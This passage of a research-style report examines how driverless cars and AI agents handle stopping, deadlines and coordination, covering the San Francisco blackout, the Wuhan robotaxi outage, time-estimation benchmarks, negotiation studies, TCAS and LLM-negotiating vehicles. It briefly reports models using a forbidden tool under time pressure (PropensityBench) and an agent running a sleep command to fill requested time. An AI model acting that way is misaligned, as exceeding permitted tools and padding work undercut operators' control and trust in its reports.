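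In earlier research that Kröger and Brettin describe, whether a stop is acceptable depends on how often cars stop, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the stop. A designer who tests one car on an ordinary day may find all three acceptable. The blackout made stops more frequent and slower to resolve, and it left many cars stopped at junctions that emergency crews needed.

A shared fault can stop a fleet even without a queue. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted on roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police suspected a system failure and recorded no injuries, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

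Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that some of the cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. Videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of them, according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. China suspended new permits for driverless cars a few weeks later. Backup equipment in each car is little help if every car depends on the same service and that service fails.

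### Blocked ambulances and new rules

The obstruction continued after the blackout. Gioino reports that a Waymo car blocked ambulances during an active shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

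A stricter instruction to stop when unsure would help keep cars from driving past police cordons, but it would also leave more cars stopped in front of ambulances. In both situations, the car needs to recognise an emergency and work out which way to clear the area, which is considerably harder than stopping.

NHTSA said that emergency scenes are not rare exceptions and called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency, meaning the system is inadequate even when nothing is broken. It promised to meet developers by the end of the month and threatened enforcement. The letter gave no count of incidents and set no time limit for clearing a road. NHTSA added in its press release about the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had begun work on guidance and national performance standards.

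Texas and California had already passed laws, though much of their practical effect came in 2026. Texas's Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles and to explain to emergency crews how to deal with them. The vehicles must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition if their driving system fails. That requirement alone would not have kept San Francisco's streets clear during the blackout, because the problem was cars that had already stopped.

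California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, addresses that problem more directly. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to send a company an electronic message marking off an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. Companies must also provide a dedicated emergency telephone line. At the San Francisco hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted a legal response time of 30 seconds with the roughly 50 minutes one dispatcher had spent on the line.

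An order to leave works only if the car can carry it out. At 5.32 and 5.37 p.m. during the blackout, the city sent companies messages to avoid the fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car was fully blocking a street nearby, and at 5.53 a dispatcher was still on hold trying to have it removed. If a car can't move until a remote worker answers, either the message must reach that worker before other requests in the queue, or the car must be allowed to clear the way without an answer.

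### Getting a stopped car moving again

Regulators' rules are detailed about when a car must reach a minimal risk condition but much vaguer about what happens next. Under the EU rules that Kröger and Brettin examine, a fully automated car may leave that condition only after its own checks, or a human operator, confirm that the cause has gone. The international standard for minimal risk manoeuvres always requires a person to be involved in restarting. The rules don't cover what to do if the cause persists, or if the car has lost a backup but can still drive.

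National rules also differ. In Germany, if the car can't produce an acceptable manoeuvre, the remote operator may have to suggest one, which the car carries out if its driving system accepts it. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that can't move itself. The German approach can clear a road faster, but under the Swiss rule the person deciding whether to move the car can look under it first.

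Whether a stopped car should drive on depends on why it stopped and where it is. Suppose a car pulls onto a motorway shoulder because of heavy rain, and the rain then clears. The car can drive normally again, but it would have to accelerate from rest into fast traffic, and an operator may reasonably judge that staying put is less risky. Restarting on a slow city street would be much easier. If the car stopped because of a steering fault, better weather makes no difference.

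In two sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants, Kröger and Brettin drew branching diagrams of what might follow each of five causes of a stop. In most cases the car could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. In some it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its design limits. Many branches ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective system. A stop on the shoulder could also become unsafe as traffic changed, so the operator couldn't treat it as the end of the emergency.

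They did not measure crash rates, and the risk levels in their illustrations are only examples. Their work shows which decisions a rule has to cover, but not how often each option would cause harm. They also limited it to privately used cars, noting that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from a fleet. If every restart needs a person, a fleet that stops together also creates a queue like the one in San Francisco.

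Neither San Francisco case fits well within rules about leaving a minimal risk condition. Cruise's software did not classify the car's first stop as a suitable stopping place, so checks meant for leaving one would not have applied. Waymo's cars were waiting partway through a journey. Smith argues that a system that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't may belong at Level 3, where a person provides the fallback. A rule that applied to every unplanned stop, however the software classifies it, would avoid this difficulty.

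### What stopping has prevented

The second stop in the Cruise crash is one of the few documented cases in which stopping probably reduced an injury. The car dragged the woman for 20 feet (about 6 metres) before a mismatch in its wheel rotation triggered that stop. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (about 30 metres). The check that triggered the stop did not need to recognise a person, which supports the argument for simple triggers that work even when the car has misunderstood its surroundings.

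Broader figures are harder to interpret. NHTSA's review of Cruise covered 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians, of which five ended in a collision and three in an injury. The other 1,108 may include many cases in which stopping prevented a crash, but also cases in which the car swerved, the pedestrian stepped back or a collision was never likely.

Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in the city than human drivers. If that figure is right, it is strong evidence that the cars drive safely overall, and banning them because of the blackout could lead to more deaths. But the figure reflects everything the cars do, including keeping their distance and obeying speed limits, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from stopping when unsure. A comparison of crashes also leaves out patients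 whose ambulances arrive late.

Nobody has published a count of the times a driverless car stopped, harmed no one and later moved on, so reports of blocked streets cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. Nobody has systematically compared stopping with what would have happened if the same cars had continued. At a dark junction in San Francisco, continuing might have cleared the way for an ambulance or caused a crash.

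Reports under the new UN rules would not fill this gap, because manufacturers don't have to report completed stops in unsafe places. SAE International, in a comment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, adds that manufacturers would not have to report conflicts with other road users during such a stop either, and that the rules don't define an unsafe place. A car that stopped correctly in front of a fire station could count as a success in this reporting category.

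### The data that would settle it

Companies would need to record the cause, location and duration of every unplanned stop, how it ended, and whether it blocked or endangered anyone. They would also have to publish the distance driven, so that others could calculate rates. California already collects some of this information, but San Francisco cannot see the details because Waymo claims they are confidential. The city has asked the state to reject such claims for stops on public roads.

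A company could estimate the effect of letting cars continue without waiting for confirmation by recording each action a car proposed and whether the remote worker approved it. Suppose workers approved 9,990 of 10,000 proposals. Engineers could simulate the ten refused proposals to estimate how many would have ended in a crash, then compare that with the harm from 10,000 waits. They would also need to check the approvals, because workers make mistakes and a junction may become safer while the car waits.

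Researchers could also compare crashes, near misses and delays at dark signals before and after Waymo's software change, allowing for differences in traffic and the size of each outage. A regulator could permit a trial at quiet junctions that randomly assigned cars either to wait for an answer or to cross cautiously after a fixed time.

Any of these studies would need a lot of data, because serious crashes are rare. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings during the blackout had led to a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300 crossings, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Records from one city's worst evening can show a queue, but measuring the crashes that waiting prevents would take records from many cities and several companies.

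## Whether an agent can tell how much time it has

Waymo's cars at dark junctions waited for an answer however long it took. A car that is still moving can't do that, nor can an agent bargaining towards a deadline. Several of the proposals described so far rely on such a system to judge when to stop thinking, which requires knowing how long it has already spent and how long the situation will allow. Any clock can measure the time spent, but the time allowed depends on the road, the patient or the other party. Most experiments on language models test only whether they can tell how much time they have spent, and the models often get even that wrong.

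### Tokens are not seconds

A language model receives text and produces text, and nothing in that process measures time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) points out that a model has learned how long people take over tasks, and a developer can put the current time in its input. But it has no access to its own speed or to the time since it began its answer. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre processor, 8 over the internet and 20 on a home computer.

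A model could convert tokens into seconds if its speed stayed constant, but speed changes with the number of other people using the same server. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, ran the small model Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The table shows the results for answers that included reasoning.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
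|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 2.1 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Speed of each answer | 35.8 tokens per second | 17.4 tokens per second |
| Average time to a finished answer | 39.4 seconds | 87.4 seconds |
| Answers ready within 45 seconds | 79.2% | 1.4% |

An answer arrives in time only if, roughly,

n ≤ r(s − t₀)

where n is its length in tokens, r the speed, s the deadline and t₀ the time at which the first token appears. With a 45-second deadline, the model could write about 1,500 tokens on the quiet server and 600 on the busy one. If it had learned to stop at 1,500, it would take more than a minute and a half on the busy server.

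The fixed delay on each call to a model varies between connections too. In *Held While Waiting* (2026), it was about 3.5 seconds in one set-up and about 1 second in another. An agent also spends time on work that produces no tokens. According to *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running code and other tools took 54 to 73 per cent of agents' time, so an agent that only counted its tokens would miss more than half of the elapsed time.

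Models do worse under time pressure even when their speed is constant. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent of them when the world paused while it thought, and 14 per cent when the world kept moving. It completed 30 per cent when the world advanced by exactly one second for every 64 tokens it generated. Unpredictable server speeds therefore seem to explain only part of the drop.

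### How well models estimate their own time

Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how many seconds they would take on each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program, and then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The estimates of two small open-weight models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were closer on average but were not reliably related to the actual times.

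The models' time estimates weren't much better after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8, but on longer jobs with tools it reported 30 seconds for runs of ten minutes. The models seem to guess from how hard a task sounds. Garikaparthi confirmed that the task labelled harder finished sooner in 11 pairs of tasks, and GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two of those pairs.

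Some newer models do much better. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three recent agents 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects, and asked them to work for the whole of a set period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock. Each agent attempted every task with three different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

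| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Extra working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times too long or short | 1.9 times as long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times too long or short | 5.0 times as long |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times too long or short | 12.1 times as long |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. In one run, the researchers asked it to work for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, started counting from that point, and answered after 15 minutes. Running Fable and Astra in each other's software changed the results only modestly, so most of the difference came from the models.

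The test asked agents to work for a set period, and running over is easier to forgive there than missing a deadline. Astra overran by more than 5 per cent in 34 per cent of its runs, usually by a small amount. In 14 of the 158 runs whose records the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish its work and then run a sleep command to fill the time.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko separately asked the agents to predict how long each task would take if no working time was set. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. Astra could keep to a time someone gave it but was much worse at predicting how much time it needed.

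Estimating how long a finished run had taken was easier than predicting how long one would take, provided the record contained clues about time. Sol's estimates of its finished runs were typically within about 7 per cent of the actual duration, but once timestamps and other clues were removed from the record, its estimates were wrong by a factor of more than five. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, all three agents were almost exactly right.

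### A job offer against the clock

An agent may know the time and still not act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model play a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had to agree on salary, signing bonus, holiday and other terms. Each had a private table showing what every option was worth to it. Their interests conflicted on some terms and matched on others, so some deals were better for both than others. At each turn, an agent could accept the other's latest offer, make a new one or walk away.

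Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate speech, the program deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, so a 90-word message used up 36 seconds. Both agents knew this rule. In half the negotiations they learned the limit only at the start, and in the other half every message also showed the number of seconds left.

With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4 per cent (12 of 300) to 32 per cent (97 of 300). The offers were worth about the same with and without it. After allowing for the deadline and the value of the offer, the odds that an agent would accept were more than six times higher with the countdown.

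The model could already negotiate a deal. When the researchers replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine turns, it reached agreement in 98 to 100 per cent of negotiations. The timed negotiations without a countdown had lasted 6.7 turns on average, so most were long enough to reach an agreement. A turn limit is easier to manage, though, because an agent can count the turns in the conversation and a long message uses no more of the limit than a short one.

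The countdown did more than supply a number. When the researchers replaced it with an instruction to act with urgency because the deadline was approaching, the agents made even more deals overall, although the instruction didn't include the time left. They seem to have needed a push to act on the deadline. A constant push is a crude remedy because it is the same with five minutes left as with five seconds, so it could make an agent settle when it should keep looking.

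Sehgal and colleagues later tested two other changes. In one, every message repeated the original time limit. In the other, the agent had to work out the elapsed and remaining time itself before each move. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each test had its own new comparison runs.

| Change tested | Model | Limit given once | With the change | Time left in every message |
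|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit repeated | GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| Limit repeated | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| Limit repeated | GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| Agent tracks time | GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| Agent tracks time | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| Agent tracks time | GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Tracking time helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, but it did not help GPT-5-mini. When the researchers stopped deducting time for speech, GPT-5-mini reached a deal in at least 95 per cent of negotiations if it was given only the time limit, but in 21 to 60 per cent if it also had to track the time.

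The countdown's benefit was statistically clear in five of ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever made a deal with or without the countdown, perhaps because it bargained poorly. When Qwen3-8B was told the time limit only once, it reached agreement in about 31 per cent of negotiations without extended reasoning and in none with extended reasoning, because it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per turn and ran out of time. All these models date from 2025, and the study had no human negotiators for comparison.

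Urgency can also make an agent less cautious. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in scenarios where the permitted tool kept failing. On average, the models used a forbidden tool in 46.4 per cent of scenarios under mounting time pressure, compared with 18.6 per cent under no pressure.

### Relying on old information

An agent that ignores the passage of time may also act on outdated facts. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios. In each conversation, an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that depends on it. A share price may need checking again after a minute, but a published regulation probably won't. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, each with a different length of time before the last question, and asked people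 whether the agent should check again. They kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed on the answer.

They then tested 18 models, scoring them so that random guessing would earn 50 per cent. The best model scored just over 55 per cent without timestamps, and none scored above 65 per cent with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models check more often, including when people thought the earlier answer was still good. Models also checked more as conversations grew longer, which suggests they judged the age of information partly by the number of turns. When Qwen3 models reasoned before deciding, they cited a timestamp in fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

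A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training small open-weight models on the researchers' examples produced large gains, so the weakness is at least partly due to a lack of training. The later AgentTime experiments didn't test this skill, and an agent that tracks time accurately during a task could still rely on an outdated price.

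### Clocks, countdowns and watchdogs

A clock tool lets an agent tell how much time has passed, if the agent uses it. Fable's ten minutes of thought show the weakness of relying on the agent to do so. Stating the remaining time in every message removes the need to check the clock, but in an ordinary conversation no message arrives while the agent is in the middle of a long answer.

The agent also depends on being given the correct time. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose actions such as refreshing expired data, and fed the elapsed time directly into its internal calculations. It chose correctly in 93 per cent of cases, but in only 33 per cent when they shuffled the times between questions. A version trained with ordinary timestamps in its text reached 99 per cent. For simple deadline checks, they recommend plain code instead of a language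 model. Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, gives a further reason to use code, though from only eight scenarios. Small models that had perfectly judged whether a stated deadline had passed lost 25 to 62 percentage points of accuracy when he changed the format of the question.

A watchdog timer works whether or not the agent knows how much time it has. It is usually a counter that runs separately from a computer's main program, which has to reset it at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the counter reaches zero and restarts the computer or puts the machine into a safe state, much as a railway vigilance control applies the brakes when the driver stops responding.

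Designers need to choose carefully what resets the timer. A model that keeps repeating the same reasoning still produces tokens, so a timer that any output could reset might never run out. In the Waterfall train accident, the weight of the driver's legs held down the safety pedal in a similar way. For an agent facing a deadline, only a valid decision should stop the timer, and the agent should be unable to extend it. The timer must also run out early enough for the fallback to prevent harm. The timer can enforce that time limit, but a car approaching an obstacle needs sensors and an estimate of the road surface to work out what the limit is.

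Barazandeh and colleagues tested a timer of this kind in a simulated laboratory. A model decided whether to accept a sample, and the software rejected the sample if no valid answer arrived in time. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, and accepting a bad one lost 1. With 60 seconds to answer, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.123 higher when it reasoned first than when it answered directly. With 2.1 seconds, the difference was 0.005.

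Some of the model's most valuable answers arrived too late to be used. In a further test, reasoned answers that missed the 2.1-second deadline would have been worth about 0.25 more than rejecting the sample, compared with 0.05 more for those that met it. A designer can recover some of the lost value by requesting a quick answer and a reasoned one at the same time, then using the quick one if the reasoned one is late. In tests, this brought a small gain at 1.78 times the cost of reasoning alone.

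It also matters when the timer starts. When Barazandeh and colleagues started the clock at the measurement instead of at the request to the model, preparing and queuing the requests was enough to make at least 96.5 per cent of answers miss the 2.1-second deadline. A timer that started only when the model began to think would not have included that delay.

Besides a timer, the agent needs a suitable fallback. In simulations described in *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a program that switched to a faster planner when time was short reduced late plans from nine per run to none, although the researchers assumed the planning times instead of measuring them. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to adjust how computing tasks for automated vehicles share resources, and that falls back on the last settings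 or a simple rule. Old settings may be adequate for scheduling computing tasks, but not for steering a vehicle.

### Which of the four answers still work

An agent that weighs each moment of thought has to estimate how long the next piece of thinking will take, so this approach suffers most if agents can't judge time. If the agent overestimates by a factor of three, it will often act too soon, and if it underestimates, it may act too late. Training in games that keep running while the model thinks can teach it to hurry without making an explicit estimate. But the games that Schneider and colleagues used advanced according to the number of tokens generated, so their model never practised on a server that suddenly slowed to half its speed. An agent that judges time poorly can still weigh whether to keep thinking, within a limit that a separate timer enforces.

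An agent doesn't need a sense of time to hand over control or stop. A simple counter can measure the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 gives a driver to take over, and the car can then stop if it is safe to stop there. It is also acceptable for an agent without a sense of time to continue operating, if something outside the agent ends the operation.

Keeping a proven escape available is the most reliable approach. The braking check described earlier works however long the model takes. AESOP assumes a maximum delay, which a timer can enforce if the designer has chosen a fallback for late replies.

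Agents without a braking distance need a different fallback. A negotiating agent's owner could set a minimum acceptable deal and have a separate program step in ten seconds before the deadline to accept the latest offer that meets it. This would protect against the agent's poor timing, but only if the other side had made such an offer by then.

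## What to do while several agents have not agreed

A timer can make one agent act before a deadline but can't make two agents agree. In the timed job negotiations described earlier, two copies of the same model often ran out of time without a deal. Two cars approaching a gap that only one can use have the same problem, and they keep moving while they negotiate.

### Why nobody can guarantee agreement in time

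Computer scientists illustrate the problem with two generals camped on opposite sides of a valley. They will win if both attack at dawn, but an army that attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley.

General A proposes the attack and general B agrees. But B doesn't know whether the reply got through, so B can't be sure that A will attack. If A confirms, A has the same doubt about the confirmation. Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so they attack either way. The other general must then attack even without receiving it, so the exchange would have worked without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, and the generals can't coordinate with none.

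The proof rules out certainty, but a high chance of success is still possible. If one messenger in ten gets caught, sending five with the same message leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance that none arrives.

Two cars at a narrow gap have an easier task than the generals, because the only danger is that both enter at once. Suppose each car waits by default and enters only after receiving the other's promise to wait. A car that makes this promise keeps it whether or not the message arrives. A lost message then delays the cars but doesn't cause a crash.

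Lost messages are not the only obstacle. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that computers may never agree even if every message arrives. Their result holds under these conditions:

- messages can take any length of time to arrive;
- computers can run at any speed and have no shared clock, so nobody can distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one;
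- one computer may crash without warning;
- the computers follow a fixed procedure with no random choices;
- they must choose between two values, either of which can win, and no two may choose differently.

Under these conditions, every procedure can run in a way that the computers never decide. The proof shows that from at least one starting point either value could still be chosen, and that an unlucky order of messages can keep both values possible forever.

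Engineers avoid this problem by changing the conditions. If the computers make random choices, they can reach agreement with probability 1, though not by any fixed time. If messages have a known maximum delay, the computers can treat silence as a crash. Under Paxos, a family of protocols that keeps copies of a database consistent, two computers never settle on different values, but they may make no progress while the network is unreliable. That delay is usually acceptable for a database but may not be for a moving car.

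Each agent therefore needs a default that is safe without an agreement. For the two cars, that means being able to stop before the gap. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop. If it starts negotiating 100 metres from the gap, it has about five and a half seconds before it must begin to brake.

### What each side gets if talks fail

The table gives illustrative costs for two cars meeting at the gap, in seconds lost, with a crash counted as 1,000.

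| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | Each loses 10 | A loses 4, B loses 0 |
| A goes | A loses 0, B loses 4 | Each loses 1,000 |

This is a version of the game of chicken. Each car does best by going while the other waits, and both do worst if both go. In the textbook version, drivers who both swerve lose little. Here, if both cars wait, each loses ten seconds before one moves.

Nothing in the costs favours either car going first. If they can't communicate, each could go with a small probability p. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour when going and waiting have the same expected cost:

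1,000p = 4p + 10(1 − p)

This gives a p of about 1 per cent. Both cars then wait in 98 per cent of meetings and still crash in about one in 10,000.

They can do much better by agreeing on an order. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among possible agreements in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Under his solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

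where u is what each party gets from the agreement and d is what it gets if talks fail. The two values of d together form the disagreement point. If both cars wait when talks fail, each is at −10, and the options compare as follows:

- A goes first: 10 × 6 = 60
- B goes first: 6 × 10 = 60
- they toss a coin: 8 × 8 = 64

The coin toss wins. But suppose everyone knows that A's software always waits and B's doesn't. If talks fail, B goes first and loses nothing. B therefore has no reason to accept a coin toss, so A loses four seconds at every meeting. The negotiating agent from the previous section, which accepts any offer above its owner's minimum just before the deadline, has a similar weakness. An opponent who learns the minimum can offer exactly that and wait for the deadline.

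A's designers could retaliate by making their car go when talks fail. That improves A's position only if B backs down. If B's designers do the same, every failed negotiation ends in a crash. It is safer to keep the cautious default and discourage exploitation in other ways, for example by recording and fining drivers who push in.

Agents can also get stuck if they are all too cautious. At an American four-way stop, a driver who arrives at the same time as another yields to the one on the right. If four cars arrive together, each has to yield to its neighbour, and nobody might go. Random delays can break the tie. If two cars each pick one of ten starting times at random, they pick the same one a tenth of the time. They can then stop and pick again, provided each starts slowly enough to notice the other moving.

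### Ships that hold course and ships that give way

Sailors deal with this problem by settling who yields before they meet. Under the international collision regulations of 1972, when two power-driven ships in sight of each other are crossing and might collide, the one with the other on its right must give way. The other must hold its course and speed so that its movements are predictable. If two such ships meet head-on, both turn right.

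The regulations also cover a ship that fails to give way.

| Situation | Ship that must give way | Ship that holds its course |
|---|---|---|
| The ships are at risk of colliding | Takes early and substantial action | Keeps its course and speed |
| The first ship is clearly not taking appropriate action | Must still give way | May manoeuvre to avoid a collision |
| The first ship can no longer prevent a collision alone | Must still give way | Must do whatever best helps to avoid a collision |

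The crews don't need each other's consent or a working radio to take their roles, as long as they see the same situation. However, the regulations set no distances for these stages, so the crew holding course has to judge when the other crew has waited too long to give way. If it turns too early, it may steer into the path the other crew has just chosen.

Another rule requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or to gain time to assess the situation. This is hard to reconcile with the duty to hold speed, so the rule is most useful to the ship that has to give way, or before the roles apply. In fog, when ships can't see each other, neither has a right to hold its course, and both must be ready to slow down.

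### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Aircraft have less time than ships, so a machine assigns the roles. TCAS, an airborne collision avoidance system, tracks nearby aircraft by radio and calculates whether any is on course to come too close. About 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude, it tells the crew to climb or descend.

If both aircraft have the system, the first unit to choose a direction sends the other a message restricting it to a compatible one, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number reverses its choice. This works because every aircraft has a different number and both units apply the same rule, even though the number is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb.

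On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The single air traffic controller on duty was late to notice that they might collide. Germany's accident investigators reconstructed the final minute.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
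| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

The controller wanted the Tupolev to pass below the Boeing, but the TCAS instructions would have taken it above. Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The controller didn't know what TCAS had told the crews, and TCAS didn't account for the controller's instruction. The investigators found that the international rules on whether crews should obey the controller or TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

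Aviation authorities had been warned in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew obeyed a controller instead of TCAS. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. A later version of the software is better at reversing its instructions when one crew isn't complying.

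Designers of AI agents can create the same conflict by giving an agent two sources of instructions, such as a central scheduler and direct messages from other agents. Even if both sources are reliable, every agent has to know the same rule for which one takes priority.

### Cars that negotiate while they drive

Fixed rules can't anticipate every conflict between vehicles, so researchers have tried having cars exchange messages. *CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models negotiate for simulated cars. When the software predicts a conflict, it groups the cars involved. Their models take turns sending messages of up to 18 words, such as an offer to slow down or a request that another car do so. An evaluator scores each round for safety, efficiency and agreement, and the models use its criticism in the next round.

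A separate, faster planner drives each car throughout the negotiation. It keeps plotting a path from the latest sensor data and the last intention it received (stop, slow down, hold speed or speed up), so the car can still steer and brake when the negotiation is slow. When the researchers included the models' response time in a test of merging traffic, the driving score fell by only about 7 per cent.

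*CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same low-level controller but lets the negotiators consider several plans in each round, so two cars are less likely to keep repeating incompatible demands. Negotiation stops after at most three rounds. If no plan has reached a score of 0.85 out of 1 by then, the cars use the best one, even without a consensus.

The table shows the share of simulated tasks that the cars completed with full marks. The rule-based cars follow fixed traffic rules. LMDrive is an earlier system in which a language model drives each car without negotiating.

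| System | All tasks | Crossing junctions | Merging | Changing lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 20% | 17% | 30% | 0% |
| Rule-based | 72% | 72% | 90% | 25% |
| CoLMDriver | 80% | 72% | 92% | 50% |
| CoLMIN | 81% | 78% | 90% | 63% |

LMDrive's cars were good at avoiding collisions, but sometimes two of them stopped close together, each yielding to the other, and neither moved again. Negotiation can also cause this. When Liu and colleagues removed the grouping step, so that cars negotiated without first working out which of them were in conflict, the cars kept stopping. They covered about 10 per cent of their routes and did not get full marks on any task.

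Fixed rules did about as well as CoLMDriver at junctions and in merging traffic, where the right of way is usually clear. CoLMDriver's prompt also includes such rules, for example that a car turning left yields to one going straight. Negotiation helped most with lane changes, but that category has only eight routes, so the gap between CoLMDriver and CoLMIN is about one route. With pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic added, the rule-based cars succeeded at 50 per cent of junction tasks and CoLMDriver at 44 per cent.

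CoLMIN's cars reached a consensus in 86 per cent of negotiations, compared with 34 per cent for a baseline system. But the negotiations took longer, 9.5 seconds on average instead of 8.1. A car at 50 km/h travels 132 metres in 9.5 seconds. If it began negotiating 100 metres from a narrow gap, it would have to start braking about four seconds before the negotiation ended.

Neither system guarantees that the car can still stop safely if negotiation fails. CoLMIN's scoring also allows agreement to compensate for danger. Safety counts for half the score, consensus for 30 per cent and efficiency for 20 per cent, so a plan with a safety score of only 0.7 could reach the 0.85 threshold if it scored perfectly on the other two. A safer design would reject any plan below a minimum safety score before considering whether the cars agree on it.

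The default matters more in *FACA* (Singh and Chandra, 2025), a scheme in which small robots keep moving while language models discuss whose task is more urgent. Software of this kind usually pushes two approaching robots directly apart, which can leave them stuck face to face. *FACA* turns that push 90 degrees, always in the same direction, so the robots circle each other like cars on a roundabout. The discussion can change which robot gets priority, but the robots can pass each other without waiting for the result. The method treats robots as points that can turn freely, so it would be hard to use for cars in narrow lanes.

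### Bargaining that ends in deadlock

Two language models can fail to agree even when failure leaves both worse off. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, had two copies of a small model divide road space. One represented all the automated vehicles on a road and the other all the human-driven ones. Both claimed a share in each of up to five rounds, and they reached a deal as soon as their claims added up to no more than the whole road.

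If the two sides never agreed, the software divided the road in proportion to the number of vehicles of each kind. It also reduced the value of any settlement by 10 per cent for each round after the first. With twice as many human-driven vehicles as automated ones, the fallback would give the automated side a third of the road, but after the reduction that share would be worth about 22 per cent of the road. Each side would have been about 52 per cent better off accepting the same split in the first round.

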